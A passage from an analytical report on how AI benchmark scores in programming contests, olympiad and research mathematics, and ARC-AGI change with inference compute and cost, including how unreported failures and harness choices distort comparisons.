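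A month later, at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems and that it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote candidate solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 produced correct answers to 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last one. Google's Gemini solved 10, including one that no human team solved.

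The system's 11 correct first submissions out of 12 don't amount to a pass@1 of 92%, because it chose each submission from an undisclosed number of candidates. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its compute budget for IOI 2025 either, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 213 points to 533 in a year came from better models and how much from more inference compute. The two olympiads also had different problems.

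### A gold medal with a published budget

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) shows how the score changes with the inference compute budget, which OpenAI's olympiad result does not. The team used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Their system, GenCluster, wrote up to 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks in IOI 2025 and grouped them by their outputs on 100 generated inputs.

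GenCluster then ran a tournament. One program represented each group, and gpt-oss-120b judged it against representatives of other randomly chosen groups in ten matches. The system submitted programs from the groups with the most wins, up to the usual 50 per problem. Its score rose from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, a gain of 57 points, or 9.5% of the total available, per tenfold increase. The final score was ten points above the best silver medallist's, which is a thin margin for a single run.

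Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 each, and the tournament took another 7.3 billion. Using the tournament's tokens to double the number of programs would add only about 17 points at the measured slope, whereas the full selection procedure beat random choice from the same pool by 147 points. Random choice from 5,000 programs per subtask scored 300.10, less than GenCluster scored with 50.

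The selection experiments also show that o3's simple rule doesn't carry over to every model. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning gave gpt-oss-120b 277.36 points, fewer than picking at random. Length helped only when choosing a representative within a group, where the program with the longest reasoning gave 446.75 points and a random one gave 406.49. Samadi and colleagues caution that a long chain may also reflect confusion or unproductive exploration.

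They also varied serial compute by changing the maximum number of tokens per program. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B scored higher than the gpt-oss models with short limits but lower with long ones. Qwen3's score levelled off after about 48,000 tokens, while the other models kept improving up to their maximum lengths. These scores assume unlimited submissions, so they measure whether any of 5,000 programs was good enough.

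With the 50-submission limit restored, GenCluster finished 87 points behind OpenAI's system. About half of that gap came from one problem, on which OpenAI scored 65 and GenCluster 22. If the curve continued at the same slope, GenCluster would need about 33 times as many programs to catch up. But the slope is an average over problems, and more programs may do little for the one that accounts for about half the gap.

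### Contests in 2026

In 2026, an AI system outscored every human contestant on an olympiad problem set for the first time. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports 535.4 points out of 600 at IOI 2026 for a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra, under the human rules on time, internet access and submissions. The human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The Nemotron-based system's total is almost the same as OpenAI's in 2025, but the gold threshold fell from 438.3 in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, which suggests that the later problems were harder.

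The same work reports the gains from training and inference separately for a smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC. On the IOI 2025 problems, extra training raised its score from 130 to 291. A method called GenCorrect, which repeatedly writes programs, evaluates them and uses the feedback to improve them, then raised it to 468. Inference compute added slightly more than training, 177 points against 161, although the gain from inference may well have depended on the training. The final score is also higher than GenCluster's result with gpt-oss-120b.

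OpenAI also did well at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's model narrowly lost to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the heuristic division, where contestants seek the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. The 2026 exhibition match included the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions. OpenAI's system solved all five problems and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

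Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* does give the compute cost of a win, $1,300 for first place against 804 human participants in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. This single figure doesn't show how well the agent would have done with $130 of compute.

### The slopes and the role of tests

Four of these results include enough information to calculate a slope. The table shows olympiad scores as a percentage of the 600 available points.

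| System and test | Quantity increased | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode with grouping, CodeContests validation set | Programs, 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 21.0% to 34.2% | 4.4 |
| AlphaCode 2, Codeforces | Programs, 100 to 1,000,000 | 25% to 43% | 4.5 |
| GenCluster, IOI 2025 | Programs per subtask, 50 to 5,000 | 55.4% to 74.5% | 9.5 |
| o1-ioi without selection, IOI 2024 | Submissions per problem, 50 to 10,000 | 26.0% to 60.4% | 14.9 |

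The olympiad awards partial credit and Codeforces problems are all or nothing, so we can infer little about the models from the difference between 4.5 and 9.5. A more important difference is that the official judge checked every program in the o1-ioi row, a form of oracle feedback. The slope in that row is close to the 17 points that Brown and colleagues found on SWE-bench Lite. The other three systems could submit only 10 or 50 programs per problem, so their slopes also include the losses from imperfect selection. All four slopes are well below the 30 points on the o1 chart, but that chart covers a different subject and probably measures mostly the effect of longer reasoning.

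Extra inference compute improves results in programming because running a program takes little compute and gives useful feedback. A system can discard most bad candidates before submitting anything, and a reasoning model can use a failed test to find its mistake. The judge's verdict also helps. Once it showed that GenCluster had solved a subtask, the system could use its remaining submissions on others.

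Voting is a poor way to choose among programs when few are correct. Samadi and colleagues ranked groups of programs by how often their outputs agreed with the rest of the pool and scored 314.22, only 14 points above random choice. AlphaCode did well by starting with its largest groups, but it had already removed every program that failed the example tests.

The tests also have to catch wrong programs. Li and colleagues found that in earlier programming datasets, at least 30% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They added tests to CodeContests and cut that share to 4%. Tests as weak as the earlier ones can make accuracy seem to rise faster with extra compute than it does.

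OpenAI also evaluated its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style tasks spanning several files. It couldn't use its hand-built selection methods there because the tasks have no public tests.

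## Developers' results in competition and research mathematics

Mathematics has no equivalent of running a program against a set of tests. The AIME avoids this problem because every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which anyone can mark with an answer key. Olympiads and research journals require proofs, which take experts hours to check unless someone writes them in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer verify every step.

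### From the AIME to the olympiad

When OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, voting over 64 samples added 5 points per tenfold increase in samples. Going from there to 1,000 ranked samples added more than 8 points per tenfold increase and brought the score to 93%. Gains normally shrink near 100%, so the switch from voting to ranking, a better selection method, probably explains much of the faster rise. A score of 93% means missing only one question in 15, so by late 2024 the exam had little room left to separate strong systems, at least at large compute budgets.

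The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Wei of OpenAI puts this at 90 minutes per problem, compared with about 10 on the AIME. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 out of 42, the gold-medal threshold, and only 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher.

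Neither company gave a compute budget. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that the team had increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours late in the project, with "surprising gains" on an internal test set, but she gave no scores or token counts. Google DeepMind said its system explored several solutions in parallel and had extra thinking time, a collection of worked solutions and some general hints.

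The contest's time limit restricts serial compute but not the number of chains of thought a company can run in parallel, which could be one or ten thousand. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) gives 50 tokens per second as a typical speed. At that speed, one chain could reach about 800,000 tokens in a session.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to comparisons made on these terms. He imagined a team of six students whose leader gives them extra days, lets them all work on the same problem, submits only their best solution, and quietly withdraws if they find none. Students who might miss a bronze medal under the normal rules could then reliably win gold. Publicly available models did far worse on the 2025 problems (xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%), but without the companies' compute budgets, outsiders cannot tell how much of that gap came from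 better models and how much from more compute.

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's olympiad problems, according to the news agency AFP. Extra compute can't raise a perfect score, so the olympiad then has the same limitation as the AIME.

### The unit-distance problem

Research problems have no such ceiling. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

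After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of inference compute and plotted the success rate, which developers rarely do for a research problem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that the internal model succeeded about half the time at the largest token budget. If failed runs use as much compute as successful ones, a proof at that budget takes about two runs' worth of compute on average.

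The success rate from fresh runs is a fair measure for this one problem, but the problem is on the chart because a model had already solved it. OpenAI found the proof while testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures. Averaging in problems that the model never solves would lower the curve and make it less steep, because their success rate stays at zero however much compute is used.

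A curve for a single problem can still show whether longer reasoning does better than starting again. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses the pass@k formula to calculate a baseline that treats each block of compute as a fresh attempt. Under this baseline, a model that succeeds 50% of the time at the full budget would succeed 6.7% of the time with a tenth of it. If the measured rate at the smaller budget were below 6.7%, one long run would be more likely to succeed than ten short ones.

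This can happen because an unfinished attempt may already contain a workable strategy and need only more tokens to become a proof. Rybin compares an OpenAI curve for longer reasoning with simple best-of-n sampling and finds that longer reasoning scales better.

Rybin also estimates what the unit-distance proof cost. OpenAI released about 120 pages of summarised reasoning. He assumes the original reasoning was 20 times as long, which gives 2,400 pages, or at most 1 to 2 million tokens. Two million tokens would cost $100 at $50 per million, the highest raw inference cost he knows of, and $540 at $270 per million, his figure for GPT-5.5 Pro's public price.

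The estimate is proportional to the compression factor, which is a guess. If the original were 100 times as long as the summary, the range would be $500 to $2,700. EPRINC's *LLM Solves 80 Year Old Math Problem* (2026), from an energy-policy research group, gives 32 hours and roughly $1,000 but includes no derivation. At 50 tokens per second, a single chain would produce 5.8 million tokens in 32 hours, roughly three to six times Rybin's count. Both estimates cover only the successful run, not failed runs on the same problem or OpenAI's spending on the rest of the collection.

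Human help can also replace compute. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered a similar approach, but dropped it because such attempts take a long time and often fail. A hint that points to the right approach could save a model many failed attempts, so a cost figure means little unless the developer also says what the prompt contained.

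### OpenAI's August and October results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten more results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra, including new bounds on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and solutions to three Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, an average of $200 per result, at the prices of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra turned out to cost about twice as much per token as Sol, so a customer would pay closer to $400 per result. Neither figure appears to include the later work of writing the manuscripts or translating the proofs into Lean.

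In its announcement, OpenAI calls the ten results "a selection" and says the $2,000 covers the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems". The total therefore probably excludes problems the model failed to solve. It is less clear whether it includes failed attempts on the ten it solved. Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving, although he took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result.

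According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In October, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. The share solved is lower if any of the 372 count only as progress. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them.

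The August figure of $200 per result may leave out failed attempts, whose cost can be roughly estimated from October's 9% success rate. If the August model had also succeeded on 9% of the problems it tried, and failures had cost as much as successes, each result would have cost about $2,200. The August problems were long-standing and important, so the true success rate may have been lower and the cost higher. The October release reports a success rate at only one budget. To measure how the success rate changes with budget, OpenAI would have to run the same 4,000 problems again with a different one.

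### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests models on problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, had few rules. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and estimates in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. It initially believed that a sixth proof was also correct, but changed its view after the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

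That result is weak evidence about inference compute because the score combines the effects of training, repeated attempts and human judgement. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts by hand. The model solved two problems at first and at least three more as its training continued.

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves, recorded the costs and recruited 30 expert referees. Each referee graded anonymous solutions as if reviewing for a journal. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

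| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

The first three systems rely mainly on the same model, so they show fairly directly what extra compute added. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil did better. It lost one problem to server errors at OpenAI, but on the nine it finished, it passed on six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on four. ProofCouncil cost 30 times as much on those nine, which gives a slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase in spending. With so few problems and only one run each, a single changed verdict would move that slope by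 7.5 points. (Momus used a different model, and its developers say that timeouts corrupted its run.)

ProofCouncil spent $36 to $86 on each of the four problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also passed, and $313 and $712 on the two that ProofCouncil passed but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not. Its most expensive attempt, at $951, was on a metric geometry problem that no system solved. More compute helped on problems that were slightly too hard for the single model, but not on the hardest one.

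The results depended as much on the referees as on the compute budgets. On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived its answer from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and cited a published paper that contains no such theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the systems tended to explain routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the difficult ones. A developer that counted every confident proof as a success would therefore overstate the benefit of extra compute.

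The choice of problems also affects the scores at low compute. Before the test, the organisers tried candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 at its high and xhigh settings, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two candidates because a model found a quick route to the answer through existing literature. None of the models solved any of the final ten problems, but this score of zero partly reflects that selection.

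### Counting the failures

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes achievements like the unit-distance result as "an existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge released the proof in November 2026 and found it with the company's model, Claude. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks. One correct proof shows that a model can solve a problem under the conditions of that run. Measuring how accuracy changes with inference compute requires success rates on the same problems at two or more known budgets, with the failures counted each time.

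Tao made a similar argument about research results in a 2026 lecture, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026): "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also objected that developers often leave out the cost, the number of attempts, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Leaving out failures distorts cost most when success is rare. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, c the average cost of a successful attempt and f the average cost of a failed one. Then

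cost per solution = c + f·(1 − s)/s.

A developer that announces only its successes reports only c, the cost of the successful attempt. The formula's other term, for failed attempts, is small when most attempts succeed, but at a success rate of 3% it is 32 times the cost of one failed attempt. The table applies the formula to three tests with published failures.

| Test and system | Success rate | Cost per solution, successes only | Cost per solution, failures included |
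|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 50% | $11 | $23 |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 | up to $127 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 3% | $233 | about $10,000 |

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean for at most $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none. The 492 conjectures in OEIS Open, which concern integer sequences, are more obscure and have a limit of $50 each. Its figure of $127 assumes that every failed run used the full $50. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives the average cost per solved conjecture as $10 and the maximum as $47, which suggests that the average covers only successful runs.

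Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* covers Google DeepMind's results from May 2026. It quotes the company as saying that its agent resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If the cost was $300 for every problem attempted, each solution cost nearly $12,000 on average.

The list of attempted problems also needs checking. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) started with 100 conjectures that a model had selected as open. Six turned out to have published solutions, and the model had solved two others while compiling the list. The study excludes these eight and reports 9 successes out of 87. Counting them as successes would have raised the total from 9 to 17.

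Failures also help show whether more attempts would solve more problems. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. If the model had a 0.4% chance on every problem, 250 attempts at each would solve 63% of them. If it could solve only 0.4% of the problems and did so on the first attempt, further attempts would add nothing. Rybin thinks the second case is closer to the truth.

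Further runs of GPT-6 Astra mostly support him. Adamczewski and Bloom report that it settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but settled none of 56 others in 172 attempts. It settled three more conjectures once or twice each in three or four attempts. The successful runs on the first conjecture cost between $47 and $271, so reporting only the cheapest would understate the cost of a success, even before counting failed runs. The extra runs raised the number of settled conjectures from two to five and total spending from about $20,000 to over $220,000. The share of conjectures settled therefore rose by roughly 4 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending, although the runs varied in budget and set-up.

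OEIS Open gives a better estimate of the slope, because each model tried every conjecture in its test set and Adamczewski recorded how much it had spent when it solved one. The share solved rose by about ten percentage points per tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200 per conjecture. But Adamczewski took the curve from longer runs by agents that knew their budgets, so it may understate performance at smaller budgets. The conjectures also come from a neglected part of mathematics. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and the model may have been the first to seriously attempt them.

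## ARC-AGI, where cost is reported beside the score

The organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark insist on a compute budget, which the mathematics results rarely included. Each of François Chollet's original puzzles, from 2019, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed area, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the best language models took four years to go from 0%, with GPT-3, to 5%, with GPT-4o.

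In December 2024, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, began requiring every result to include its cost, after testing a model that could be run at very different costs on the same puzzle. It explains in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that developers can "buy" additional accuracy, so a score without a cost is "marketing, not science".

### The o3-preview test

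That model was an early version of OpenAI's o3, now known as o3-preview. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran it with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024. The tests used 100 semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, and 400 public ones.

| Test set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
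| Public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| Public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

All four costs assume $80 per million tokens. (ARC Prize's own table still has $167 in the third row, from an older and higher price.)

On the semi-private tasks, the score rose 11.8 points for about 172 times the compute, or 5.3 points per tenfold increase. On the public tasks it rose 8.7 points, which is 3.9 points per tenfold increase if compute again grew 172-fold, or 4.5 if it grew 86-fold, as the token counts did. Two settings per test set are only enough to calculate a slope, and the slope is imprecise. Solving two more or two fewer semi-private tasks would change the semi-private slope by almost a point.

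Both slopes are far below the 30 points on the o1 chart, partly because o3-preview started from a high score. The extra compute also went to more parallel samples rather than longer thinking, since each sample on the semi-private set used about 56,000 tokens in both settings. The extra samples roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, a separate collection of puzzles in the same format. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training contributed to the scores. Cheaper methods scored nearly as well. A large ensemble of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, scored 81% on another private set.

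### Three prices for the same run

OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so every published cost was an estimate based on some other price. ARC Prize twice changed the price it used for these estimates.

| Estimate | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025, at o1-pro's price | about $200 | about $34,000 |
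| December 2025, at o3-pro's price | $26 | $4,560 |

In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, until o3 had an official price. In December 2025, it switched to the much lower price of o3-pro. The number of tokens stayed the same.

The revisions affected whether o3-preview fit within the $10,000 limit per run on ARC Prize's public leaderboard. The six-sample run on the semi-private set would have cost about $20,000 at o1-pro's price, which is over the limit, but $2,680 at o3-pro's price. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. Even in its cheaper setting, o3-preview cost about four times as much as a person under the original estimate, forty times as much at o1-pro's price and five times as much at o3-pro's price.

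### The o3 that OpenAI released

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles launched in March 2025, o3 scored 1.9% and 2.9% at the same settings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 was a smaller model than the preview, with a different architecture, and that OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI data. OpenAI had also added image input, tuned the model for chat and other products, and offered customers less inference compute than the preview had used. The drop from 75.7% to 53% therefore can't be attributed to less compute alone.

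ARC Prize could not finish the high-effort runs at first because most requests failed or timed out. o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of them right, while the smaller o4-mini answered 29 and got 89% right. ARC Prize kept these figures off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, which suggested that the missing tasks were harder. By June it had high-effort scores of 60.8% for o3 and 58.7% for o4-mini, so the partial results had been 21 and 30 points too high. Any curve of accuracy against compute can overstate accuracy in the same way if its most expensive runs often time out and the evaluator leaves out the unfinished tasks.

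### Were o1 and o3 ever compared fairly?

ARC Prize's December 2024 chart, published three months after OpenAI announced o1, showed o1 scoring 25% to 32% and o3-preview scoring 76% to 88%. In his essay for Forethought, Ord objected to reading the difference as three months of progress, as many readers had, because the two models had never been tested at the same cost. The cheaper o3-preview setting used more than ten times as much compute as the cheapest o1 setting, and the expensive one used more than a thousand times as much. Some of the difference in score must have come from using more compute.

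Ord drew a line through each model's points and concluded that o3 was probably better than o1 at a given cost. He wasn't sure, because o1's curve would have flattened at some unknown score before reaching o3's budget. The comparison was harder still because o3 had been specially trained on ARC puzzles and o1 hadn't. Ord was more confident that the full o1 had matched o1-preview's scores at about a third of the cost.

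The release of o3 provided a partial answer. The Decoder describes the released model as about 20 points better than o1 on ARC-AGI-1 and more cost-effective, without direct training on the puzzles. This supports Ord's guess that OpenAI had made real progress between the two models, but we can't tell from it how much of o3-preview's lead would have remained at equal cost.

### The leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

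By June 2025, ARC Prize had tested enough systems to compare many of them at similar cost. At around $0.40 per task on ARC-AGI-1, o4-mini at high effort scored 58.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 33%, but Pro cost 15 times as much.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | o4-mini, high | 58.7% | $0.41 | 6.1% | $0.86 |
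| June 2025 | o3, high | 60.8% | $0.50 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro, high | 59.3% | $4.16 | 4.9% | $7.55 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 16,000 thinking tokens | 35.7% | $1.25 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

The o3-pro row shows a clear plateau, since o3-pro cost eight to nine times as much as o3 on both tests and scored slightly lower. No system that ARC Prize had tested by June 2025 scored above 9% on ARC-AGI-2, and at that level of ability more thinking made almost no difference. Raising the released o3 from low to medium effort roughly doubled the cost and increased the score by one point, or about one task in 120.

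Progress on ARC-AGI-2 came quickly after that. ARC Prize reports that the winning entry in the 2025 Kaggle competition, which limits how much compute an entry can use, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. DeepSeek's model then achieved 2.5 times that score at a fifth of the cost, although on a different hidden set of tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition reached 91.25%.

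ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* also gives the scores at lower effort. On ARC-AGI-1, the model scored 84% at low effort, 87% at high and 89% at max. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 46%, 56% and 61.4%. Going from low to max effort added 5 points on the easier test and 15 on the harder one. On both tests, the step from high to max added less than the step from low to high. ARC Prize describes this flattening in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* as typical of the lines that join one model's effort levels.

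DeepSeek's model solved at least three of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at high effort but failed them at max. Each setting was run only once, so some of that is presumably luck, and a difference of a few points between neighbouring effort levels deserves little weight.

ARC-AGI-1 scores no longer separate the strongest models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries between June and November 2026 all scored 98.5%, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Carbon. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 89.2% in June to 95.8% in November, with GPT-6.2, so that test will soon have the same problem. Both tests can still show which model reaches a given score most cheaply.

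### Ord's cost forecast

In January 2025, Ord estimated that o3-preview's expensive setting cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. He expected the cost to fall fourfold a year, because better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold and the price of compute would fall by a factor of 1.4. At that rate, a thousandfold gap takes five years to close. His best guess was that AI systems would take years, but less than six, to exceed 88% at human cost.

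It took at most 18 months for a model to pass 88% at human cost. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek's model scored 89% at $0.02 per task, 150 times cheaper than Ord's figure for a human, and another model may well have passed 88% at human cost earlier. The forecast of "less than six years" was correct, but the reasoning behind it was much too pessimistic, since a fourfold annual decline from $3,000 would have brought the cost down only to about $320 by July 2026.

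Part of the error comes from Ord's starting point, the expensive setting, which was on a nearly flat part of the curve where o3-preview needed 172 times the compute to gain 12 points. A new model that scores 12 points higher at the same cost makes that 172-fold increase unnecessary. Where the curve is this flat, a modest improvement in the model can replace a great deal of compute.

That still leaves a 1,300-fold fall, from $26 to $0.02. Cheaper tokens, shorter reasoning, better training and practice on similar puzzles could all have contributed, but we can't separate their effects using the leaderboard. Ord had warned that he based his rate on past gains in training efficiency, and that inference efficiency might improve faster or slower.

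### ARC-AGI-3, where more effort can cost less

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so thinking longer before each action does not lower the score, though it may cost more.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the score and total cost of the semi-private test at six effort levels. ARC Prize ran each effort level with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

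| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: total cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

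With the Standard harness, going from medium to max effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost almost in half. The likely reason is that a model that works out a game early needs fewer moves, and every move requires another call to the model. More thinking per move can then mean less compute in total. A chart with dollars on the horizontal axis would show a curve running backwards, and anyone who assumed that a higher effort setting meant more compute would have the sign wrong. (The low setting is odd in another way, because it scored half as much as no reasoning at all.)

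The harness affected scores more than the effort level did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% without reasoning in the Provider Adapter, but only 62.7% at max effort in the Standard harness, and the second run cost more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped its oldest messages as the history grew, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra are consistent with its account.

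Differences in harness also complicate comparisons between generations. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July with the Standard harness, and GPT-6 scored 99.9% in September with a different one. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise in two months.

### Price, compute and practice

Reporting cost lets a buyer compare two models at the same spending, but cost is a poorer measure of compute. ARC Prize reported that the released o3 cost $2.52 per task on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort in April 2025 and $0.83 at high effort in June. It had found that o3 used more tokens at high effort than at medium on the same tasks, so most of the fall presumably came from a lower price per token. On a chart of score against cost, however, the model appears to have become more efficient. Token limits are also imprecise. ARC Prize found that Claude's token use stayed closer to its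 thinking budget than Gemini's, which followed the budget only loosely.

Training on the public puzzles is harder to correct for. In its cheaper setting, o3-preview scored 7 points higher on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones, though the public tasks may be easier. ARC Prize thinks the released o3 was probably exposed to the puzzles indirectly, even without deliberate training, because they are freely available online. Hidden tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. This training can raise the model's score at every budget without adding to the cost per task, and the gain looks the same on the leaderboard as a general improvement in reasoning.

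## Budget sweeps under one protocol

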